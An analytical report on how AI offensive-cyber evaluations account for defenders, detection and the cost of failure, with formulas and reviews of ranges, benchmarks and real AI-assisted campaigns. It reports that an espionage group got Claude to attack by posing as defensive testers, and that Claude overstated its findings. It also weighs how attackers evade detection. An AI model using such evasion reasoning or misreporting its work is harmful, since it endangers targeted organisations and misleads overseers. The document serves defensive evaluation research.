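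A test on a real network may not show whether failed attempts had consequences, even though real networks have security teams. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that ARTEMIS, a system of cooperating AI agents, outperformed nine of ten human participants on a university network of about 8,000 hosts (connected machines).

The university's IT staff knew about the test, and when their security systems flagged something ARTEMIS did, they approved actions they would otherwise have blocked. The network was monitored, people could respond, and nobody could reset it between attempts. But the approvals removed the consequences of being detected, so in that respect the test was no harder than one on an undefended range.

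The results are still good evidence that an agent can find real flaws on a large, untidy network that nobody designed as a puzzle. The comparison with people is also fair if the staff made the same allowances for them. But the results can't show how far ARTEMIS would have got without permission. Each approval marks a moment when a hostile attack would have met resistance. A log showing when the first approval came, and what ARTEMIS had achieved by then, would therefore be better evidence of how such an attack would go than the final list of flaws.

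### Dynamic Cyber Ranges: defenders that respond

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested an attacking agent on simulated networks, first alone and then against AI defenders that repaired weaknesses, watched for intrusions and responded during the attack. Some of the networks came from MHBench, an open-source platform, and others from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for military and government clients.

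| Network | Attacker alone | Attacker against a defender |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | Captured every flag | Captured none, against the most effective defence |
| MHBench, 30 machines | Captured every flag | Captured none, against the most effective defence |
| CYBER RANGES, military intelligence scenario | Took all 16 machines | Took none |
| CYBER RANGES, company scenario | Took 11 of 13 machines | Took 45% fewer machines, at a third of the speed |

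Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise this as a cut in attacker success to between 0% and 55%. The 55% seems to be relative to the attacker's result on the undefended network. A 45% fall from 11 machines leaves six, which is 55% of 11 but 46% of the 13 machines on the network.

The experiment shows that an AI defender can stop an AI attacker, at least on these networks. It is less clear how much of the effect came from penalizing failed attempts, because the defenders also repaired machines. The first round of repairs on MHBench took between 3 and 15 minutes, depending on the model. A defender that fixes a flaw before the attacker reaches it would beat even an attacker it never detected.

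The time limit makes the result even harder to interpret. MHBench sessions lasted 60 minutes, so an attacker scores zero whether the defender delayed it for an hour or shut it out permanently. The company scenario had no such limit, and there the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its speed but still lost some machines.

That scenario also shows that a defender can detect an attack quickly without stopping it. One defender ran on alias2-mini, a small model that can run on a company's own computers. It detected the attacker ten times faster than a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 and removed malware that Opus had left in place. But it didn't replace the compromised credentials, and it locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender, so a test that scored only detection speed would have wrongly ranked alias2-mini above Opus.

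The 0–55% range may not apply to a real company. In one of the three defensive set-ups, a single defender had full administrator rights on every machine and could change them all at once. Few security teams could use that power freely during a working day, because they also have to keep the company's services running.

The defended results also cover only four networks, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues observe that every contest between two AI agents unfolds differently, so the number of repeats matters. If an attacker fails in a single run, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 95%. If it fails in all ten of ten runs, that upper limit drops to 26%.

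The researchers also have a commercial interest. Six of the nine work at Alias Robotics, whose model is one of the defenders, and the other three work at CYBER RANGES. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* promotes dynamic ranges as "the only viable mechanism" for keeping national defence systems up to date. This doesn't make the results wrong. Outsiders can use MHBench to check some of them, but the CYBER RANGES scenarios are not public.

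### AgentCyberRange: defences on some networks

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. In the hardest version, the agent started with only the address of its entry point. It had 500 steps and two hours to take over as many machines as it could, and the test software restored the network between runs.

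A few of these networks have anti-virus software that blocks common attack tools. Some machines restart from time to time, which cuts off an intruder who hasn't set up a way back in. Many machines are there only to waste the attacker's time. Selected networks come closer than most to penalizing each failed attempt, because an AI agent defends them and reacts to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins or noisy scans.

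GPT-5.5 did best, with an average success rate of 31.7%, or 43.9% if a success in any of three runs counts. Liu and colleagues call the lower figure "Pass@3 (Avg.)", although it is the average result of single runs, which most evaluators would call pass@1. The higher figure, their "Pass@3 (Max)", is the usual pass@3. The lower figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can't restore the network.

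Scores varied a lot between single runs. Kimi 2.6 scored 12.2% in the single attempt the paper reports, more than twice its 5.7% average over three attempts.

The 31.7% is also an average over eight networks with different defences, and only four of the networks require any evasion. To learn how much the defences hindered the agents, a reader would need results from the same network with its defences on and off, as in the experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues.

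The agents' behavior is more informative than the average. When anti-virus software deleted a file that an agent was using to keep its access, the agent could alter the file and quickly get back in. The deletion set the agent back very little and didn't stop it from trying again. A firewall that rejects a request and does nothing more has the same weakness.

The agents also kept running into honeypots and left warnings in the logs. Liu and colleagues say that such signals could expose the attack to defenders on a real network. Even an agent that can change its tools to get past a scanner may be detected because it tries so many ways in.

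### StealthBench: a penalty after the run

Evaluators can penalize noisy behavior without building a defender. In *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026), eight models each attempted 14 tasks five times. After each run, three AI judges read everything the agent had done and voted on whether it had been careful. A run counts towards the "safe success rate" only if the agent solved the task and at least two judges voted that it had been careful. No model scored above 54%.

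Dawson and Wood, two security researchers, based the tasks on 11 real incidents in which agents had found genuine flaws but behaved carelessly. In one, an agent found a working access key for the target's systems, then included it in a file it uploaded to the target. This put the key in the target's logs, and the key stopped working within hours. A benchmark that only tested whether the agent could find the key would have recorded a success.

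The benchmark also has a "reckless solve rate", the share of runs in which the agent solved the task but the judges failed its conduct. Adding this to the safe success rate gives the ordinary success rate. Both rates matter because a safe success rate of 54% can describe very different agents. If the reckless rate is 6%, then 90% of the agent's successes were clean, and its main problem is that it often can't solve the task. If the reckless rate is 36%, only 60% of its successes were clean, but an ordinary benchmark would score it at 90%.

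It helps to check these rates against the number of runs before using them. Five attempts at each of 14 tasks give each model 70 runs, and so at most 70 solutions. Dawson and Wood leave out runs that failed for technical reasons, so the denominator may be smaller than 70 and may differ between models. A score of 54% would be 38 successes in 70 runs. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 66%, and five attempts at the same task provide less information than attempts at five different tasks.

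The larger problem is that the AI judges' verdicts can differ from what a company's security software would detect. The judges review every command the agent ran, whereas the software monitors only what reaches the company's systems. Some of the judges' rules also have little to do with alarms. For example, an agent can fail for letting its private notes get into a report, which no intrusion detector would detect. A judge might also approve a request that a commercial product would flag at once. Nobody has yet compared the verdicts with those of human experts. The judges also agreed less about unnecessary noise than about the handling of passwords and keys, and noise matters most for the consequences of a failed try.

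The agents' instructions didn't mention stealth, but a real attacker would surely ask for it. The scores may therefore understate what these models could do with better instructions. Telling an agent to be discreet doesn't always work, though. Dawson and Wood report that agents in their real-world work made such mistakes even when told not to.

The tested models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol but not the Astra models. In newer results from a different set of tests, which measured individual skills, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85%. On evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol scored 51%.

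So the model that got through Zero Energy in every completed run was hardly better at evasion than the model that never got through. The 52% is an average over several tests, not the chance of escaping notice in any particular attack. But it is a good reason not to assume that stealth improves as fast as other abilities.

### The checklist applied

| Test | Starting access | Reset between runs? | Monitoring | Response during the run | Penalty in the score |
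|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | On the network | Yes | None | None | None |
| Zero Energy | On the network, with unintended access to internal systems | Yes | Security software on the machines | Automatic protection only | None |
| ARTEMIS | On a real university network | No | The university's own systems | Staff approved actions they would have blocked | None |
| Dynamic Cyber Ranges | An entry point | Yes | AI defenders | AI defenders | None, but the attacker can lose access |
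| AgentCyberRange | An entry point | Yes | On some networks | On some networks | None |
| StealthBench | A web application | Yes | AI judges, after the run | Blocked or slowed requests in some tasks | A noisy success doesn't count as safe |

If evaluators kept the logs from an undefended test, they can still estimate what consequences failure would have had. They can check whether the first alert in each run came before or after the agent reached its goal. If nothing was monitoring the agent, they can replay its traffic through ordinary security software and see what the software flags.

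Suppose that an agent succeeds in all 12 runs, but in nine of them it sets off an alert before it reaches the goal. It would have succeeded in only three runs, or 25%, if defenders had cut it off at the first alert every time, and in all 12 if they had ignored every alert. Against a company that acts on some alerts and misses others, its success rate would fall somewhere in between. Evaluators can narrow this range by counting only the alerts that such a company would investigate.

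This method assumes that the agent would behave the same way if defenders could stop it, which may not be true. An agent that faces no consequences for being noticed has no reason to be quiet, so its logs may make it look clumsier than it would be in a real attack. It might also recover from losing one machine by using another that the defenders had missed. Either would make the true figure higher than 25%.

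A better test would run the same agent on the same network with the same defender, who watches in every run but responds in only some of them. The agent would get the same instructions each time, including a warning that someone may remove it from the network. The defender could repair a weakness only after an alert gave it a reason to, because otherwise the test would mix the effect of being noticed with the effect of better security. With enough runs of each kind, the difference between the two success rates measures how much the agent's mistakes lower its success rate on that network when a defender responds to them.

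## Calculate the chance of success before the attacker is stopped

An experiment like that would help evaluators estimate the stop probability, the chance that a failed live attempt ends the attacker's campaign against that target. From this and the chance that a single attempt works, a reader can calculate how likely an attacker is to succeed on a system that nobody can reset.

### The formula

Let p be the chance that each live attempt succeeds, and h the stop probability. The attacker succeeds on the first attempt with probability p. To get a second attempt, they have to fail without the failure ending the campaign, which has probability q = (1 − p)(1 − h). The chance of succeeding on exactly the second attempt is therefore pq, on the third pq², and so on. Adding these up gives two results:

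- With at most k attempts, the chance of success is p(1 − q^k) / (1 − q).
- With no limit on attempts, it is p / (p + h − ph).

If h is zero, the first formula becomes 1 − (1 − p)^k, the usual formula for pass@k.

The second formula also has a simpler explanation. Each attempt can succeed, with probability p, or fail and get the attacker stopped, with probability (1 − p)h. Otherwise the attacker tries again under the same conditions. The odds of success are therefore p to (1 − p)h, so doubling the stop probability h halves the odds.

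For an attacker who succeeds on 5% of attempts, the results are:

| Stop probability (h) | Success within 10 attempts | Success within 100 attempts | Success with no limit | Average attempts made with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 99% | 100% | 20 |
| 1% | 39% | 84% | 84% | 17 |
| 5% | 33% | 51% | 51% | 10 |
| 20% | 19% | 21% | 21% | 4 |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 2 |

In the top row, which represents a test with no defender, the chance of success more than doubles when the attacker goes from 10 attempts to 100. At a stop probability of 20%, the extra 90 attempts add only about one percentage point, because the attacker rarely gets to make them. To have a 90% chance of success against that defender, the attacker would need a 64% chance of succeeding on each attempt.

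Wei and colleagues allow only one run against a target that nobody can reset, which in effect sets h at 100%. For an offline copy, h is zero, and most live systems fall somewhere in between.

An alert should count towards h only if it leads to the attacker's removal. If defenders notice 80% of failures, respond to half of those, and remove the attacker in half of their responses, h is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. For an attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt, using the 80% detection rate as h would lower the estimated chance of success before removal from 21% to 6%.

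Defenders can take a long time to remove an attacker they have detected. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) reports 20 contests between AI attackers and AI defenders on two simulated networks. The defenders took from 8 minutes to over two hours to detect an attacker, and they never detected three of them. In all ten contests on the company network, the attacker took over at least two machines. In one of those contests, the defender detected the breach within 21 minutes but still lost four machines.

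### The same skill, rehearsed and live

Suppose an agent produces a working exploit in 1% of its runs. An attacker with an offline copy of the target can make 500 runs, which gives a 99% chance of finding at least one exploit that works on the copy. If the transfer rate is 0.8, the chance that the attacker finds an exploit and it works on its first live use is 0.99 × 0.8, or 79%.

Suppose another attacker has the same agent but no copy of the target, so every run is on the live target and each failed run has a 20% chance of ending the campaign. The formula gives 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.2 − 0.002), or about 5%. The first attacker is about 16 times as likely to succeed, although both would have the same pass@1 on a benchmark.

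The comparison favors the live attacker because it counts a whole run as one attempt, even though any failed try within the run could reveal the attacker.

It also gives the first attacker only one live use of the exploit. If that use fails, there is still an 80% chance that the campaign continues. If each later use also had a 0.8 chance of working, independently of the first, the overall figure would rise to about 95%. If the exploit failed because the copy didn't match the target, later uses would fail too, and the figure would stay at 79%.

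The live attacker would match 79% only if the stop probability, h, were about 0.26%, meaning that about one failure in 380 got the attacker stopped. Some systems may stop attackers that rarely. AISI had AI agents look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its own systems, with the same detection tools as the real ones, and one basic commercial alerting system flagged nothing the agents did. AISI also has more advanced monitoring, but in a company that relied on the basic system alone, h could be close to zero and rehearsal would matter much less.

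Offline work can also improve the agent itself. Using eight GPU-hours, Wei and colleagues raised an agent's score on a set of beginners' hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting score. If an attacker could raise a live p of 5% by the same proportion, to 7%, the chance of success at h = 20% would rise from 21% to 27%. This estimate may be optimistic, because some of the methods they tested need a target that the attacker can reset.

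### Add the price of failure

Irregular notes that live defences affect how much a success costs as well as how often it happens, but its expected cost per success counts only the price of the runs. To include the rest, let c be the cost of a run and L the average value of what the attacker loses in a failure. An attacker needs 1/p runs on average to succeed once, and (1 − p)/p of them fail. The expected cost per success is therefore:

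c/p + L(1 − p)/p

For Irregular's cryptographic task, p is 1.7% and c is $3.81, which gives the familiar $224 if failures lose nothing. An average success comes with about 58 failures, so even small losses add up:

| Loss per failure (L) | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|
| $0 | $224 |
| $10 | $802 |
| $100 | $6,000 |
| $1,000 | $58,000 |
| $10,000 | $578,000 |

Once a failure costs the attacker more than $3.88, the losses exceed the computing bill.

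An L of $1,000 is plausible for an attacker using a bought exploit. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) suggests a price of $10,000 to $50,000 for such an exploit. If one failure in ten exposes a $10,000 exploit and makes it worthless, L is $1,000. Public exploits cost nothing to replace, so L could be close to zero for an attacker who relies on them.

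The formula also shows whether an attack is profitable. Murray and colleagues model a small ransomware gang that hopes for about $100,000 from each victim who pays, and estimate that 30% of victims pay. A technically successful attack is then worth about $30,000 on average. The gang makes a large profit if each success costs $224, but loses money if each costs $58,000. It breaks even when each failure costs about $515. Irregular's task isn't a ransomware attack, so these figures only illustrate how sensitive the gang's profit is to L.

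This calculation works only for an attacker who can replace whatever they lose and carry on.

### Long intrusions and fast attackers

During a long intrusion, even successful actions, such as reading a file, can also expose the attacker. If each action has a probability a of ending the attack, whether or not the action succeeds, the chance of surviving n actions is (1 − a)^n. With 200 actions and a 1% risk on each, that is 0.99^200, or 13%. To have a 50% chance of surviving all 200, the attacker would need to reduce the risk to about 0.35% per action.

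The Hugging Face intrusion shows where this model fails. Even with a 0.01% risk of being stopped at each action, the agents would have had only a 17% chance of completing their roughly 17,600 recorded actions. They may have been lucky, but more likely the risk depended on when somebody would look at the alerts, and hardly at all on the number of actions.

If people have to respond to stop the attack, risk per hour is often the better measure. Suppose the defenders have a 5% chance of ending the attack in each hour. A human attacker who carries out five actions an hour needs 40 hours for 200 actions and has a 13% chance of finishing. An AI agent that does the same work in one hour has a 95% chance.

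Many networks have both a risk per action and a risk per hour, because software can block an action at once while people take time. The overall survival rate is the product of the two separate rates. If the software adds a 0.2% risk per action, the fast agent's chance falls from 95% to 64% and the slow person's from 13% to 9%. Speed helps only by reducing the hours of exposure, and it may also raise the risk per hour, since an agent that sets off more alerts per hour gives people more reason to look.

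The size of the advantage depends on how quickly the defender detects the attack. If the risk of detection were constant, Mandiant's median of 14 days to detection would correspond to a risk of about 0.2% an hour. The table compares this with two faster defenders, using the median times that GPT-6.2 Astra (15.4 hours) and GPT-6 Astra (42.6 hours) needed to get through the Zero Energy range. It treats detection as the end of the attack.

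| Time by which defenders stop half of intruders | Risk per hour | 15.4-hour attack finishes | 42.6-hour attack finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.2% | 97% | 92% |
| 1 day | 2.8% | 64% | 29% |
| 4 hours | 16% | 7% | Under 0.1% |

The newer model is more than twice as likely as the older one to finish before being stopped by a defender who needs about a day. The difference in speed between the two models hardly matters against the slowest defender in the table, and neither model has much chance against the fastest.

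Mandiant's median is only a rough guide to this risk. It excludes intruders who were never discovered, which makes defenders look faster than they are. It also excludes attackers who never got in, which has the opposite effect. The median varies widely by type of case, and for espionage it was 122 days.

Attackers were already getting faster. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals' average breakout time, from entering a network to moving beyond the first machine, fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025, when the fastest took 27 seconds. These averages exclude intruders who never got past the first machine, including those the defenders stopped. Mandiant instead measured the time between one criminal group gaining access and a second group taking it over. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group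 now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

Some criminals seem to hurry because each extra hour in a network adds to the risk of detection. Murray and colleagues cite a report by the security company Secureworks that the average time ransomware attackers spent in a network fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to less than 24 hours in 2023. Secureworks thought the attackers probably wanted to reduce their chance of being detected.

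For the same reason, a defence can be worth having even if it only slows the attacker down. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested an attacker on a six-machine network. It captured its first flag after 29 minutes with no defender, and after 53 minutes with an AI defender on one of the two web servers. The attacker still captured four of the six flags, but the delay would have given a security team that needed 45 minutes time to respond before the first flag was captured.

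### When p and h change

The formula assumes that p and h stay the same throughout the campaign and that one failure says nothing about the next. To see how much this matters, start with p and h both at 5%, which gives a 51% chance of success with no limit on attempts, and change one assumption at a time:

| What really happens | Chance of success | The formula's 51% is |
|---|---|---|
| The agent learns, and p rises by one percentage point after each failure | 68% | Too low |
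| A hidden fact makes every attempt fail half the time; otherwise p is 10% | 34% | Too high |
| The defender grows more alert, and h rises by five points after each failure | 23% | Too high |
| The defender ignores 19 failures and always acts on the 20th | 64% | Too low |
| Half of the time nobody is watching; otherwise h is 10% | 67% | Too low |

An attacker benefits from learning only if it isn't stopped during the early failures. In the first row, the agent would have to fail five times before p reached 10%, with a 23% chance of being stopped in the process.

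The second row shows the correlated failure described earlier, which happens when an exploit doesn't match the target. The average p is still 5%, but retrying helps only if the attack can work at all. Liu and colleagues found high variation between runs of their agents, which is another reason to doubt a constant p, although it doesn't show whether assuming one makes the estimate too high or too low.

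In an extreme case, p is zero. On Balassone and colleagues' second network, which represented two organisations with well-separated internal networks, the attackers took no machines while the defender was running. One made more than 80,000 password guesses, and the defender never noticed. That attacker had almost no chance of being stopped, but it still failed because it had no working route. However, the sessions gave attackers only about five and a half hours, and in earlier work an unopposed attacker needed about 48 hours to take the whole network. Balassone and colleagues think more time would not have changed the result, because the attackers had run out of ideas and were repeating the same scans.

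h also isn't constant when defenders respond to accumulated evidence. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) describes a defender who watches alerts and login attempts and acts once the evidence passes a threshold. The fourth row of the table is a simple version, in which the attacker gets 20 attempts with no risk of being stopped sooner. A constant 5% risk would allow the same number of failures on average, but the attacker could be stopped much earlier. Having a fixed number of attempts helps the attacker, unless the threshold is low.

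*When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models how decoys can expose dishonest insiders. In the model, suspicion builds up in stages of random length, and the average time to detection is the sum of the stages' averages. If suspicion of an intruder builds up the same way, a formula that assumes a constant hourly risk underestimates a fast attack's chance of escaping detection and overestimates a slow one's. Suppose detection takes 30 hours on average. With a constant risk, a five-hour attack escapes detection 85% of the time and a 60-hour attack 14%. With three stages averaging ten hours each, the figures are 99% and 6%.

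The last row of the table is for when you don't know whether anybody is watching. The right method is to calculate the chance of success for each case and then average the results, which gives 67%. Using an average value of h instead gives 51%, which is too low. The same method applies when you don't know whether a test resembles the real target.

### Stop probabilities in published risk models

Researchers have begun to publish models that estimate the harm from AI-assisted attacks. The two most relevant models multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the damage per success. Neither includes a separate probability that the attacker is stopped.

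Murray and colleagues come closest. They estimate the ransomware gang's chance of completing each stage without help from AI. For example, they give 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code and 65% for moving between machines. Multiplying their most likely values for the nine technical stages that could fail gives about 6%, somewhat below the rough figure of 10% they use elsewhere in the model. They don't treat evading defences as a separate stage, because they count detection as one of the reasons the other stages fail.

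This avoids counting detection twice, but it makes the effect of a better defence harder to see. That effect can be estimated with the odds rule. If the attacker can keep trying to get in until the defenders stop them, a 60% chance of getting in means odds of 3 to 2. Doubling the stop probability halves the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%, whatever p is. If the other stages stay the same, the whole attack's chance of success falls from about 6.4% to 4.6%.

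In their model, each gang makes an estimated 75 to 500 attempts a year, most likely 200. Using 200 as k in the formula would be a mistake because each gang spreads its attempts over different companies.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, as evidence of how well models can attack. Mythos Preview completed the network in 6 of 10 runs, which the paper treats as a success rate of about 60%. The paper calls the network the best available public proxy but says that it doesn't directly estimate success in real crime. The network had no defenders, so the 60% leaves out the risk that a failure gets the attacker stopped. If each of the 32 steps had a 1% chance of ending the attack, the rate would fall to 43%, and at 5% per step it would fall to 12%. Anterola and colleagues also ignore correlation between stages,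 and they describe all their parameter values as their own illustrative estimates.

Both models rely heavily on judgement because there is little to measure. Murray and colleagues found little historical data on failed attacks and estimated the number of attempts partly from how much work ten people could do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling (2025)*, the companion to their paper, uses ranges estimated by experts to deal with such gaps. It draws many random values from those ranges to produce a range of results instead of a single number.

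The same approach works for p and h, but if p is between 1% and 10% and h is between 1% and 50%, the chance of success could be anywhere from 2% to 92%. Better data on h would narrow that range considerably. Evaluators can collect this data in a defended test by recording every failed attempt and whether it led to the attacker's removal. If they saw 300 independent failures and no removals, they could be 95% confident that h was below 1% for that defender.

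## Adjust for the number of targets

A company that removes an intruder protects only itself. That ends the campaign if the attacker needed that particular company, but an attacker who would accept any of 10,000 companies can still try the other 9,999. With a 5% chance of success at each, the attacker can expect about 500 intrusions.

A targeted attacker wants something that only one organisation has. In July 2026, nearly autonomous AI agents broke into the Taiwanese government's systems. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that they compromised 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. An attacker who wanted those records could not have made up for a failure by breaking into a different organisation. An opportunistic attacker, who may want money or computing power, doesn't care which victim provides it.

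### Which measure suits which attacker

An opportunistic attacker's estimated number of intrusions is the number of targets multiplied by the average chance of success at each. A benchmark's average pass@1 suits this estimate, although it can mislead about any single target. The two agents described earlier both averaged 10% but spread their successes differently over the tasks. Each would get into about 1,000 of 10,000 similar targets.

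Pass@k on a single task measures k runs at one target, so it is the wrong score for an opportunistic attacker, who may instead make one run at each of k targets. Expected cost per success is more useful because it gives the average amount the attacker spends for each target compromised.

For a targeted attacker, the relevant measure is the probability of getting into one system before its defenders end the campaign. That probability depends on verified best-of-k for the steps the attacker can rehearse offline, and on the transfer rate and stop probability for the rest.

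Opportunistic attackers also spread their failures across many targets. At a 2% success rate over 10,000 companies, 9,800 attempts fail, but each company may see only one of them. Irregular considers this an advantage for attackers, because defenders have to distinguish real threats from failed attempts and ordinary traffic. It also points out that experts with large budgets could already break into chosen targets. AI might let people without that expertise run many complex attacks at once.

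### Six hundred firewalls and thirty organisations

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, published in February 2026, describes such an attacker, a Russian-speaking person or small group with low to medium skill. Between 11 January and 18 February, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, about 15 a day, in over 55 countries. They looked for devices whose management pages were open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls. This worked on devices that required only a password to log in.

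At least two commercial AI services wrote the attacker's tools, commands and attack plans, which included time estimates and expected success rates. In one case, the attacker gave an AI service the full layout of a victim's internal network and asked how to reach more machines. At several organisations, the attacker went on to take the Windows network's complete password database.

Harder attacks usually failed. The attacker's notes record closed ports, flaws that the owner had already patched, and exploits that didn't fit the target's operating system. The AI services produced accurate commands, but the attacker couldn't debug a failed exploit or adapt when a network differed from the plan. When the attacker met good defences, they moved on to easier targets.

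AWS doesn't say how many firewalls the attacker tried, so nobody can work out a success rate from its report. There were fewer than 600 victims, because some organisations owned several of the devices. Amazon found the campaign during routine monitoring, when it came across a publicly readable server where the attacker had left plans, victims' settings and source code.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group chose about 30 target organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them.

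Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. It mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data, at times making several requests a second. The group got Claude to do this by telling it that the work was defensive testing for security companies. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as using an exploit or taking data.

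Claude also exaggerated its results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its claims. The volume of activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations.

Anthropic doesn't give an exact number of successes, but if there were four among the 30 targets, the group's success rate would be 13%, well above the 2% in the example. That would be a poor chance of getting into one particular organisation, but a group with a 13% chance at each of the 30 would have a 99% chance of getting into at least one. Whether the campaign succeeded therefore depends on why the group chose those targets, which Anthropic's report doesn't make clear.

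The human checks would have made a larger campaign difficult. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the exploit. At that rate, reviewing 30 targets once each would take one to five hours, and reviewing 10,000 would take 333 to 1,667 hours.

### Campaigns reported later in 2026

Attackers soon removed most of those checks. Three later campaigns also have better figures for the number of targets. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran an AI agent alongside manual attacks. GreyNoise, which runs a network of decoy systems, followed an attack on the printer management program PaperCut. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) describes a hacker who sent agents against online shops.

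| Campaign | Targets tried | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and manual attacks, with a recovered agent session from May | Over 460 | 14, all from the manual attacks |
| PaperCut servers, 31 August to 2 September | 517 in one recorded run | At least 440 servers at 395 organisations over the whole campaign |
| Online shops, from 25 September | Over 1,200 | Over 100 |

In the May session, the agent looked at 84 installations of one product and found one vulnerable version, but couldn't exploit it because of its settings. It then chose another product, with about 25,000 copies in China exposed to the internet. It sampled around 100 of these and found three vulnerable versions, but all three required a login that the exploit couldn't get past.

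That result would reassure the owner of one of those three systems, but not the country as a whole. If the 100 were a fair sample, a result of zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, or about 750 of the 25,000. The agent could have found them by continuing to search.

The same attacker behaved differently towards a government body in Malaysia. They attacked it by hand over several days, adjusted the exploit and hid their address when they came back. The number of other systems open to attack hardly matters to someone this focused on one target.

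GreyNoise's figures for PaperCut show an attacker using both kinds of retry. The attacker's agents built a private copy of the software and a small Windows network to practise on, then attacked real servers. They went from an empty folder to control of their first real server in just under four hours. But according to GreyNoise's timeline, they had also tested exploits on servers in Africa before the private copy existed. An attacker with hundreds of possible victims can practise on a few and still have many left to attack.

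*Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, by the security company Blackpoint, describes files from 1 September that include a run against 517 targets and a list of 291 failures sorted by cause. If the list came from that run, 226 attempts (44%) succeeded, which is close to GreyNoise's count of more than 223 servers by the end of the day. In 60 of the failures, the attacker's code ran on the server but a later step went wrong. A benchmark might give no credit for those 60 attempts, although the servers' owners would certainly consider them break-ins.

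After most failures, the attackers could still try the same target again. Their software could return to unfinished targets for up to 100 rounds, and the agents used the sorted failures to decide what to change before the next round. For servers that nobody was defending, this is close to the retries that an evaluator allows on a copy of a target.

Getting into a server was also much easier than taking over the network behind it. GreyNoise saw the attackers gain full control of the Windows network at only 12 of the 395 organisations, or 3%. The attackers hadn't followed up on every victim, so their success rate when they did was probably higher.

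The agents broke into about 8% of the online shops they tried. Snorre Fagerland, the researcher who found the campaign, estimated its cost at roughly $5,000, or about $4 for each site tried and $50 for each success. A successful intrusion typically took about 23 hours. A hundred of them would take 2,300 hours one after another, but the campaign had lasted only about 500, so the agents must have worked on several sites at once.

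Some of those victims may have lost little. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the agents had reached a separate site that held only product support information. In a count of intrusions, that site has the same weight as a company's main network.

### When one failure warns every target

All these calculations assume that a failure at one target doesn't affect the others. That assumption is false if a victim discovers the exploit and the software's maker sends everyone a fix.

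Let N be the number of targets, p the chance of success at each, and x the chance that trying a target exposes the method and ends the campaign everywhere. The attacker tries the targets one after another. The expected number of intrusions is:

p × (1 − (1 − x)^N) / x

The part after p is the average number of targets that the attacker tries before being exposed or reaching the end of the list. With a 2% success rate, the formula gives:

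| Chance of exposure per target (x) | Intrusions from 10,000 targets | Intrusions from 100,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 0.001% | 190 | 1,264 |
| 0.01% | 126 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 2 | 2 |

At a 0.1% chance of exposure, the attacker tries about 1,000 targets on average and gets into 20. A longer list doesn't help, because the attacker seldom reaches the end of the shorter one. The average total can't exceed p/x, the success rate divided by the chance of exposure, so when the list is long, halving the chance of exposure raises the total as much as doubling the success rate.

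The figure of 20 is an average, and individual campaigns would vary widely. About 5% of such attackers would be exposed before breaking into any target, half would break into fewer than 14, and one in ten would break into more than 46.

The formula also implies that an attacker with a secret method has a reason to avoid well-defended targets. Suppose attacking one of them has a 0.5% chance of success and a 1% chance of exposing the method. The attack adds 0.005 intrusions on average, but the risk of exposure removes an average of 0.2 from the 20 that the attacker could still expect elsewhere. The expected loss is 40 times the expected gain, so skipping the target is the better choice unless it is worth far more than the others.

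### Fast attacks and slow patches

An attacker who works on many targets in parallel can finish before a warning has any effect. The next table keeps the 2% success rate, the 0.1% chance of exposure and the 10,000 targets, and changes what happens after the exposure:

| After the method is exposed | Vulnerable targets tried | Intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Every target is safe at once | 1,000 | 20 |
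| Protection takes one day, and the attacker tries 100 targets an hour | 3,400 | 68 |
| Protection takes three days, at the same speed | 8,139 | 163 |
| Protection takes one day, and the attacker tries 1,000 targets an hour | 10,000 | 200 |
| Half of the remaining owners patch in time, and the others never do | 5,500 | 110 |

The PaperCut attack was the fast kind. After the full launch on 1 September, the agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. They made their last recorded break-in about 31 hours after the launch, so a warning that took two days to reach the owners would have come too late to prevent any of these break-ins.

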